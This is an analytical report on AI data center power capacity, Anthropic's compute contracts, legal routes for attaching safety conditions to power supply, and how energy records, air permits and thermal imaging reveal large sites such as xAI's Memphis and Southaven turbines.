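Anthropic's path adds 4.5 GW in 2027, which looks feasible for the industry to build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that companies will add about 50 GW worldwide that year, roughly as much as the entire market had built through 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW, which he called a hunch. The higher forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind it, but the report also identifies 40 campuses where more than 24 GW in total is in advanced construction and due in 2027. Gerstner's figure would therefore be right only if many of those campuses are late or the several hundred other sites SemiAnalysis tracks add little.

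Epoch AI's dataset covers what companies have already built. At the end of November 2026, it included 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that these data centers account for 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It reports that its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

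Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest current site, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.48 million H100 equivalents. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If chips keep improving at 40 percent a year, Fairwater could then have about three times the compute that Colossus 2 has now. But the compute record for a single site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would be nearly six times Colossus 2's current compute by then. The record will therefore probably grow more slowly, unless companies expand their plans or build new sites unusually fast.

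A single training run needs less power than a developer's whole fleet. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years if the trend continued. With 2027 chips, that run would need about 2 GW and use a little over a quarter of Anthropic's projected compute at the end of that year.

Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's model database, puts the highest recorded power draw of any training run at just over 100 MW as of August 2026. Reaching 2 GW by late 2027 would require an increase of up to twentyfold. The true maximum is probably higher than the recorded one, since developers disclose little about how they train their newest models. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that the largest run will reach 2.5 million H100 equivalents on schedule.

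### Training and serving customers

Power contracts don't specify how much compute a developer will use for training. Parekh reports that Anthropic projected its 2026 training costs at more than twice its spending on serving customers, which would be over two-thirds of the two combined. Peterson assumes in a revenue model that Anthropic sells half its compute to customers.

The split between training and serving customers can change quickly in either direction. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that customers' demand appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to serve them, which gives developers a reason to train less. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the analyst Dylan Patel (2026) expects a shift toward training as AI begins to improve itself. A developer that raised training from half to two-thirds of its compute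 would have a third more compute for training without contracting for more power.

### Counting the same gigawatt twice

Fluidstack's five sites for Anthropic show how double counting happens. Developers such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 build the sites, which total 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Investors are also financing more than 1 GW of Google chips for Anthropic to put in data centers like these. Epoch AI describes the buildings and chips as two parts of one buildout. Adding up the announcements by the developers, Fluidstack, Anthropic and the chip investors would give more than 5 GW for sites with 1.43 GW.

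OpenAI's deals raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced chip deals of 10 GW with Nvidia, 6 GW with AMD and 10 GW with Broadcom. The chips have to be installed in data centers, so the 26 GW total overlaps with the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate sites. The Nvidia announcement was also only a letter of intent.

Double counting can also happen over time. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March 2026 for the Nscale campus in West Virginia, then dropped it during the summer, and Anthropic took the site. An outdated list of announcements would include the same 460 MW twice, once for each company.

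A careful analyst starts with physical sites, records each site's power once, and then links the landlord, cloud company, chip order and developer to that site. The analyst lists chip orders without a site separately and leaves out virtual PPAs because they don't power any particular data center.

Grid requests also belong on a separate list. AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than half once data centers faced stricter terms. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* similarly describes a data center announcement as "a claim on power" rather than electricity consumption.

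### Why the final user is hard to identify

A company looking for a data center site often asks the utility and local officials to sign confidentiality agreements that prevent them from naming it. The utility's customer may also be a company set up for a single project, such as Laidley in Louisiana or Green Chile Ventures in Michigan. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between an AI developer and a cloud company at a given site is "often secret".

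Companies often create a separate project company because lenders prefer to have a project's assets, contracts and debts in one place, so that they know what they can claim if payments stop. This arrangement can mislead outsiders even when secrecy isn't the purpose. At Lake Mariner, companies that TeraWulf created own the buildings, Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent. Someone who found only the power connection would see TeraWulf's name, and someone who found only Google's guarantee might conclude that Google was the user.

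Even the owner of the chips may not be the one using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. SpaceX says in its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and selling Anthropic access to capacity across both sites. Nobody can tell from Colossus 2's power supply how much of the site each developer uses.

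Parekh reports that the data center company IREN has a multiyear deal with Anthropic that it has not announced. A count of public deals can therefore miss some capacity while counting other capacity twice.

### Which signals to trust

The more money a company would lose by dropping a plan, the better the plan is as evidence of expected growth. The table gives rough losses from dropping a 1 GW plan, using the prices and terms in earlier examples.

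| Signal | Loss if the company drops the plan |
|---|---|
| Press release or target | Little beyond reputation |
| Letter of intent | Usually legal and planning costs |
| Grid connection request | Up to $100,000 for AEP Ohio's study, plus any loss on land |
| Right to buy from an unbuilt plant | Early development spending |
| Utility contract with minimum grid charges | About $0.9 billion over 12 years |
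| Generator purchase | About $2 billion, less resale value |
| Power contract with 15 years left | $3.9 billion if the power resells at $50 per MWh, $10.5 billion if it can't be resold |
| Compute contract with 90 days' notice | Up to $4 billion, less the value of using the compute |
| Buildings and utility works | About $12 billion per GW of IT power, less resale value |
| Five-year take-or-pay compute contract | $62.5 billion to $80 billion, less any rent from other users |

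A contract's length is a poor guide to the money at stake. Three months of compute can cost about as much as exiting a commitment to buy 15 years of power. A 20-year PPA is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in future growth than a five-year compute contract of the same size.

A power contract is also better evidence of a company's plans if that company would take the loss when the power went unused. Oracle's minimum payments in Michigan are direct evidence of what Oracle expects, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI's exit terms are not public. A developer's guarantee, prepayment or direct lease is better evidence of its plans.

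A contract with conditions is also a weaker signal of future compute. Cape Fear Advisors reports that AMD's commitment now depends partly on pricing and financing terms, so an estimate should give its 2 GW less weight than capacity already under construction.

### What Anthropic's contracts imply about its growth

Anthropic's scheduled payments are a more reliable basis for estimating its future compute than the gigawatts it has announced. According to figures reported by EconoTimes, it has agreed to pay an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, about three times its current rate of spending on compute. That would rent 7.3 to 9.4 GW at recent prices, within Better Data Center Project's range of 5.9 to 9.6 GW for capacity at specific sites.

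The two estimates use different evidence, but both suggest that firm contracts support roughly half to two-thirds of the 14.8 GW. The share could be higher if Anthropic pays much less than recent rental prices. At Epoch AI's estimated cost, with no profit for suppliers, the same payments would cover almost 14 GW.

About $209.5 billion of the payments due after September 2027 are conditional or terminable, so the total could be lower. If all of those payments were due before 2031 and none were made, the remaining payments would average about $53 billion a year, still a third more than Anthropic spends now.

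This evidence most strongly suggests that Anthropic expects to have about four times as much compute around the end of 2028 as it had in the third quarter of 2026. This assumes that its power capacity grows from about 3 GW to 8 or 9 GW and that the new capacity uses better chips. It could have far more, since it is still signing contracts, or less if its suppliers fail to deliver. The same method won't work well for OpenAI until it publishes its own schedule of payments.

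## Using power supply to impose conditions on AI development

A gigawatt data center needs approval from several public bodies before it can open, and any of them could in principle attach conditions. For example, a government could reserve power for developers that let outsiders test their models, or cap the power a site may use. But most officials who control power supply have no legal authority to consider AI safety. Legislatures could grant that authority, but so far they have restricted data centers mainly to protect the grid, electricity customers and neighbors.

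### Who approves a large AI site

The table lists the main public decisions in the US. A site with its own gas plant may avoid some of them, and few sites need federal land or loans.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they consider | Can they consider AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under federal and state rules | Reliability, cost, equal treatment | Only effects on the grid |
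| Large-load tariff or special contract | State utility commission | Rates, reliability, risk to other customers | Probably only under a new state law |
| Reactor license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Radiation safety, security, environment | No |
| Air permit for on-site gas | State or local air agency | Emissions and pollution controls | No |
| Zoning | City or county | Noise, water, traffic and other local effects | Doubtful |
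| Lease of federal land | Agency that manages the land | Lease terms, within the law | Yes |
| Federal loan | Usually the Department of Energy | Repayment and the program's purpose | Perhaps |

The Supreme Court limited the authority of energy regulators in NAACP v. Federal Power Commission (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the commission, the predecessor of FERC, to stop the companies it regulated from discriminating in employment. The Court held that a duty to serve the public interest is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare", so the commission could consider discrimination only where it affected rates. By the same reasoning, FERC could act if a data center endangered the grid, but not because the AI models it ran were dangerous.

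A similar case concerned Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, the reactor that Constellation is now restarting to supply Microsoft. Residents wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the psychological harm of restarting it after the accident in Unit 2. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that environmental law did not require this, because the harm was too loosely connected to any change in the physical environment. The effects of Microsoft's AI models would be even more loosely connected to such a change.

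Federal land and loans are different because the government acts as a landlord or lender and can negotiate terms. But the energy loans usually go to the power plant's owner, who would have to pass any condition on AI development to the developer through their power contract. The condition would have no effect if the developer bought its power elsewhere.

### The duty to serve customers equally

Utilities generally have to serve every customer in their territory who meets the published terms. They can treat groups of customers differently, but only for reasons related to the service. For example, AEP Ohio can demand more collateral from data centers because they request so much capacity and might not use it. The Federal Power Act similarly forbids "undue" preference or prejudice in transmission.

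Suppose two companies each ask for 500 MW at the same substation, one to train a frontier model and the other to forecast the weather. If they cost the same to serve, a utility that refused only the AI developer would probably lose a legal challenge.

One relevant difference can be that a site's power draw swings abruptly, because thousands of chips in a training run compute and pause together. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* describes a July 2026 order in which FERC told NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, to address the risks from computing loads. But a developer could smooth the swings with batteries without changing the model it trains.

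Governments can override the duty to serve. In December 2022 British Columbia suspended its public utility's obligation to connect new cryptocurrency mines, and a court upheld the decision in 2024. New York instead placed a two-year freeze on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that powered certain kinds of mining on site. Both governments wanted to save clean power or limit emissions. Mining is also much easier to single out than dangerous AI training, because the computers used for mining do little else.

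### Cutting power during a shortage

Texas has gone furthest in giving a grid operator physical control over data centers. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers customers that request 75 MW or more at one site. If they connect after 2025, the utility must install equipment that can disconnect them during an emergency when the grid operator is already cutting off other customers. The operator can also tell a large customer to switch to backup generators or reduce its use after exhausting other measures.

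The law requires a working off switch at many new AI sites, but lets the operator use it only when the grid is short of power. These shortages usually last hours, which would interrupt a training run but not end it. The state legislature would have to pass another law before anyone could use the switch to enforce limits on AI.

PJM, the grid operator in much of the eastern US, sought a similar power. It proposed to cut service to new large customers during shortages unless they had brought matching new generation. FERC rejected this in October 2026 because the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail electricity sales "to the states alone" (quoted in SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). Texas did not face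 this obstacle because its legislature passed the law itself and most of its grid is outside FERC's control.

Earlier in the year, PJM's independent market monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unlawful, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM lacked ways to manage growth in demand, but opposed "rationing" connections, RTO Insider reports. Refusing a data center is contentious even when the grid might run short, so an energy regulator is very unlikely to refuse one because of what its AI models might do.

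### The unfinished federal connection rules

The Department of Energy asked FERC in October 2025 to standardize how large customers connect to the grid. FERC has not adopted a national rule. In June 2026, it issued orders only to regional grid operators and left the national proceeding open, according to White & Case.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) required PJM to defend its current rules or explain how it would change them. The order suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at one site. It also calls for clearer application procedures, more transparency about grid upgrade costs, and new kinds of service for customers willing to limit their power use, but none of these measures concerns what a customer computes.

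Five grid operators filed proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If this worked, it would shorten one of the longest waits in building an AI site, so a government could gain less by offering faster connections in return for safety commitments.

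The limits of federal authority are also unsettled. In a December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants, FERC claimed authority over the plants' grid connections and over transmission. It declined to decide who regulates the data centers' connections, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). States keep "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales and where power plants are built, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A state legislature could therefore regulate AI through utilities more easily than FERC could, but only within that state.

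### Executive Order 14141

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, is the closest the US government has come to trading energy and land for AI safety terms. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could build frontier AI data centers and clean power plants.

The full text, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), lists terms the agencies were to put in the leases wherever the law and national security allowed. Tenants would have had to follow security standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also have had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate the national security and other serious risks of models developed, run or stored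 at the site. Companies bidding for a site had to describe the training they planned to do there.

The order also required tenants to obtain enough new clean power to match their data centers' use hour by hour, and to pay for any new transmission lines.

These terms were much weaker than a safety license. A developer had to cooperate with evaluations, but its models did not have to pass them, and the order gave the institute no power to stop a training run. The terms covered only work connected with the site, so a developer could have trained a riskier model elsewhere. The order also set a target of full operation by the end of 2027, which gave the agencies a reason to avoid conditions that might cause delay.

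President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the agencies were due to announce the winning bidders, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The order that replaced it, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers qualifying projects financial support that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output, according to ETO AGORA's text. It also seeks to exempt more data center projects from lengthy environmental reviews, the American Public Power Association reports. The government still offered developers valuable benefits but no longer asked for model evaluations in return.

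A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day. If the agencies had already signed leases containing the safety terms, those terms might have lasted longer, since a lease binds both sides.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a much stronger link between data centers and AI safety. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium.

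One condition for ending the moratorium is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others concern jobs, sharing the wealth from AI, electricity bills, the climate and union labor. Communities would also gain the power to reject a data center. Even if Congress agreed on AI safety, a dispute over any of the other conditions could keep the moratorium in place.

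The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 MW that have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. The first criterion makes it harder for developers to avoid the bill by building many small sites, though the bill does not define "at scale".

It also addresses two other ways around a construction ban. It would stop upgrades, which would probably prevent developers from refitting old sites with better chips, depending on how officials interpreted "upgrades". It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws, so that developers could not build there with American chips.

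But the bill would leave existing data centers running and would not limit what developers train there. Its safety review applies to products before release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. When its sponsors presented it in March 2026, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

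### Local ballot measures

Local voters have been more willing than Congress to block data centers. Ballots in 10 states on November 3, 2026, included 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

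Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A developer could address all three by paying for grid upgrades, cooling its chips with less water and using cleaner power, without changing how it trains or tests its models. The votes are therefore weak evidence that the public supports using power supply to control AI, though they do show that local communities can impose costs on data centers.

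The measures are also a poor tool for AI safety because each covers only one community. A developer that loses a vote in one town can look for a more receptive one, perhaps in the same county. But if enough towns refused, together they could slow the industry much as a national limit would.

### Why power could be an effective lever

The physical size of frontier AI is the first argument for using power supply to impose conditions on it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that supporters of regulating compute see it as easier to detect, restrict and measure than data or algorithms. Power supply helps most with detection, because a large training run needs a site that draws a lot of power. SemiAnalysis identified only 40 campuses that account for more than 24 GW of capacity due in 2027, few enough for one agency to know them all.

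These sites are also slow to build and expensive to abandon. A developer can copy a model to another country in hours, but it can't move a substation, a cooling system or a place in a connection queue.

Because delays are expensive, governments can offer developers faster grid connections in return for meeting conditions, as well as refuse connections to those that don't. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center more than $500 million. At the same rate, it would cost a 1 GW site more than $5 billion. A developer might readily accept outside testing and stronger security in exchange for a grid connection a year earlier. This would be easier to defend politically than a ban, and a developer would have less reason to fight it in court. However, the government would need spare capacity or a way to shorten the queue, and its offer would have to be better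 than what the developer could get without conditions.

### How developers could avoid a limit on power

The most immediate way around grid restrictions is to generate power on site, as xAI did in Memphis. An on-site plant still needs an air permit and often a gas pipeline, so governments keep some control. But a different agency decides on the air permit under pollution law, and a developer that meets the emissions rules has a strong claim to one.

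Developers could also build elsewhere. Moving a working campus is impractical, but a developer can compare states and countries when choosing its next site, especially for training, which doesn't have to happen near customers. Anthropic already has a contract for 133 MW in Norway. Controls on chips would limit relocation better than controls on power, since many countries can build gas plants but very few can make advanced accelerators.

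*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise recommends focusing on chips more than on data centers. It warns that distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could let many data centers act as one. It suggests that under an international agreement, even a site with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. With Nvidia's B200 chips, such a site would need roughly 15 MW, below the thresholds in Texas, Ohio and FERC's order.

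A constant power limit would also become looser as chips improved. At recent rates of improvement, a capped site could do more than five times as much computing after five years. A regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but that would take away power that a company had already built or contracted for.

The most basic problem is that the same megawatt can power dangerous or harmless work. Suppose a developer uses half its compute for training and half for customers, and a cap cuts its power by 20 percent. The developer could leave training untouched and take the whole cut from customers, who would lose 40 percent of their compute. A rule that applied only to training would avoid this, but enforcing it would require information about how the compute is used, which a power meter doesn't provide.

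### Power caps and capability limits

A different approach is to limit how capable models may become. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

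Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the correct word (or piece of a word) at each of N positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A probability of one in two gives a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below without further safeguards.

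This approach handles efficiency gains much better than a power cap. If a new method produced a stronger model with the same electricity, the model's perplexity would be lower and the limit would still apply. This matters because efficiency may now be improving very quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluator METR, calculated that OpenAI's models had improved on a closely related measure about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Growth in computing capacity has not accelerated nearly as much, so better methods probably explain most of the change.

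A capability limit would also fit existing power contracts better than a strict power cap. A developer that reached the capability limit could keep serving customers with its current models and use the revenue to pay for power. Under a power cap, it might owe take-or-pay charges for electricity it was not allowed to use.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training could make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

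A power cap would at least count that extra training, since reinforcement learning uses electricity too. It would also need less cooperation from the developer, because a utility can meter a site without seeing the model. But neither limit directly measures how dangerous a model is, so a government might do better to use electricity use to identify which sites to examine, and then test the models themselves.

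### Who gains from continued demand

Once companies sign power contracts, more organizations have a financial reason to oppose limits on AI. Entergy, for example, earns a return on the plants it builds, and it raised its four-year spending plan by $14 billion, largely because of the gas plants for Meta. Lenders to Anthropic's chip suppliers and landlords need Anthropic to keep paying its bills. The federal government also has a stake because it has lent money to nuclear restarts that depend on technology companies for revenue.

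Local governments can come to rely on tax revenue from data centers. Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that data centers supplied as much as 31 percent of local revenue in places where the industry was established. A county that has already spent the money on schools would find it hard to support a pause.

Opponents of a project can come to have a stake in its success. If Louisiana approves Meta's next seven gas plants, other electricity customers may have to pay for them if Meta later leaves. Once the plants are approved, a consumer group that fought them could therefore have good reason to want Meta to stay and keep using power.

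Strict contracts can reduce this pressure in one respect, because a utility that collects minimum charges during a pause loses much less than one paid only for the electricity it delivers. The utility would still worry that the customer might default, and it would lose the chance to build for further growth. The same charges also make a pause more expensive for the developer or cloud company that pays them.

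### Setting conditions before contracts are signed

Conditions would be most effective before a developer signs a power contract and a utility starts to build. At that point, the developer can still change the site's design or its security plans, and nobody has borrowed against its promise to pay. Later, a condition that delays the site could leave the developer paying for unused power, and the utility and lenders would have reason to side with the developer against the condition.

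Conditions are also easier to impose legally before contracts are signed. In its June order, FERC says that its reforms should be "prospective" and should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1956, FERC presumes that a negotiated wholesale power contract is reasonable and can change it only if the contract seriously harms the public interest. States have more freedom to revise their own tariffs, but a company could sue if new terms broke a special contract or made an approved site unusable.

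Early conditions also have a weakness, because a developer can most easily go elsewhere before it has committed to a site. A single state would therefore have to set conditions that are easy to meet or offer something valuable in return, such as a faster grid connection. Stricter conditions would work better at the national level, combined with chip export controls.

Energy regulators could already require each large power contract to state who pays if a government orders the data center to cut back or stop. They would not need to judge AI safety to do so, because who pays affects other customers' bills, which makes it part of a utility commission's ordinary work. Louisiana's commission, for example, could make such a term a condition of approving Meta's seven plants on December 16. The term would settle in advance one of the disputes that could make a pause harder to order.

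## Finding large data centers through energy records

A government can impose conditions on large AI sites only if it knows where they are and roughly how big. It could ask the operators, but outsiders can often find a large site without their help. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that frontier-scale data centers use too much power and land to be hidden. Smaller sites are harder to find, and sites that generate their own power leave fewer traces in grid records.

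### Records over a site's life

The table lists the main records in roughly the order they appear.

| Record | When it appears | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Often years before opening | Power requested and rough location | Often the customer's name, and whether the site will be built |
| Utility commission case | Before the utility serves the site | Contracted power, contract length, new plants | Confidential terms, and utilities the commission doesn't regulate |
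| Air permit | Normally before on-site generators are built | Number, type and size of generators | Power from the grid |
| Equipment order | Often a year or more before delivery | Generating capacity | Often the buyer and the site |
| Construction images | Once crews clear the land | Buildings, cooling units, substations, turbines | The chips inside and who uses them |
| Heat images | Once equipment is running | Which machines are on at that moment | How much computing the site does |

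Requests to connect to the grid are the earliest records but the least reliable, since developers may file several for one project. Utility commission cases are more reliable. A Michigan case revealed the size of the Saline Township contract and the customer's name, though companies can keep some details confidential, as Entergy did in Louisiana.

Air permits can give a good estimate of an on-site plant's size. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas granted the country's largest air pollution permit in one county, allowing up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A gas plant that burns 8 million Btu per MWh emits about 0.47 tons of carbon dioxide for each MWh, so the permit would cover roughly

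33 million tons ÷ 0.47 ≈ 70 million MWh a year,

or 8 GW running nonstop. The plant will probably run less than that, because permits set a maximum.

Equipment orders show that a company wants power, but not always where it will use it. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote to Elon Musk in July 2026 about the power supply of his AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Pallone (2026) says Musk had recently spent around $1 billion on the owner of one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines. Those turbines could go to any of xAI's sites.

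*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites research showing that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. Thermal cameras on aircraft and drones can pick out individual generators. Public satellites produce much less detailed thermal images, with each Landsat pixel covering about 100 meters across, so they are better for confirming that a known site is active than for counting its machines.

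### Counting xAI's turbines

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines there. Grid records alone would have badly understated the site's size, since its initial connection was only 8 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*.

Residents noticed the turbines first. On August 1, 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department had none. The center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the dates of what followed. The department maintained that the turbines didn't need permits because they were temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under-reported power generators* (2025) describes this as a loophole for generators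 used for up to 364 days.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the law center obtained aerial photographs that showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, and ordinary photographs could not disprove this. The law center then commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, which found 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

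In June the law center threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The law center says xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit. Thermal images from July 1 still showed 24 turbines on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The county approved the permit for 15 the next day. The law center appealed, partly because the permit did not address xAI's earlier use of turbines without one, but a local board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

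xAI did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply its second data center, Colossus 2. The state regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay less than 12 months. In August a consultant for xAI told the regulator that the company planned 16 turbines. Eighteen were on site by the end of that month and at least 27 by early January.

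Outsiders' counts of xAI's turbines fell further behind the actual number in 2026. In early May the NAACP knew of 33 turbines, but the regulator then put the number at 46, according to Clarke County Tribune's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*. A company filing in the NAACP's later lawsuit showed 57 on site by May 9, and three more arrived in June, Pallone reports. The images had shown that xAI was running turbines without permits, but the company's court filing gave the fullest count.

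Pallone's letter is less reliable on Colossus 1. It says the number there grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but the aerial photographs had already shown 35 in April 2025.

A turbine count also gives only a rough idea of a site's power. Using the capacities in Pallone's letter and the NAACP's complaint, the average turbine ranged from under 7 MW to 24 MW:

| Site and date | Turbines | Total capacity | Average per turbine |
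|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, June 2024 | 16 | 105 MW | 7 MW |
| Southaven, early 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | 18 MW |
| Southaven, June 2026 | 60 | 1,445 MW | 24 MW |

An analyst who assumed that all the turbines were like the first 16 would have estimated Southaven's capacity at about 390 MW, about a quarter of the actual 1,445 MW. The actual capacity is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, although cooling adds to the site's needs and not every turbine runs at once.

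Regulators reacted slowly. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a rule that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources, which undercut the argument that they needed no permits. Nearly two weeks later, reporters' thermal drone images showed more than a dozen turbines still running without permits at Southaven, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. The EPA had taken no action by April, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Mississippi issued a permit in March for a separate set of 41 turbines for a permanent plant.

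The NAACP sued xAI in April over gas turbines in Mississippi. The Justice Department asked the court to end the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and national security, but the judge refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

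The Memphis groups had unusually good conditions for this work because the turbines stood in the open near homes and residents were motivated to look for them. The groups would have had much less to count with the thermal camera at a data center supplied entirely by the grid.

### Official energy statistics

The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report each year. Under a 2024 regulation, operators submit their IT power, electricity and water use, waste heat, and other figures to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due by May 15 each year. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

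The regulation requires authorities to keep individual sites' figures confidential, so the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The database could help a regulator estimate the size of declared sites, but it is little use to outsiders. It also relies on operators to report, and it does not record who uses the compute or what for.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the federal government's energy statistics, publishes more detail from its regular surveys about power plants than about their customers. Owners of grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW report their generators, and the EIA publishes the details by plant. Utilities report electricity sales as totals for broad groups such as homes, businesses and industry, so the figures don't show how much a single data center uses. The EIA also surveys commercial buildings, but it removes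 names and addresses before publishing individual records.

An outsider can use EIA data to find a gas plant beside a data center, but usually can't tell from it how much power the data center uses. The data may also omit plants with no grid connection. In 2026 the EIA announced pilot surveys of data centers in a few regions, which could lead to regular figures on their energy use.

### Searching the grid for undeclared sites

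Parshall, of the Canary Institute, asks whether grid data could find sites that a developer had hidden from an international agreement. The smallest site in the study comes from a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1 kW, including its share of the server, and cooling adds about 60 percent. A 16-chip site would therefore draw

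16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW,

or about as much as 20 American homes.

The study looks at a site's average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. The load factor is about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night but close to 1 for a site that trains models around the clock. Parshall finds that a 16-chip site with its own meter would almost always stand out.

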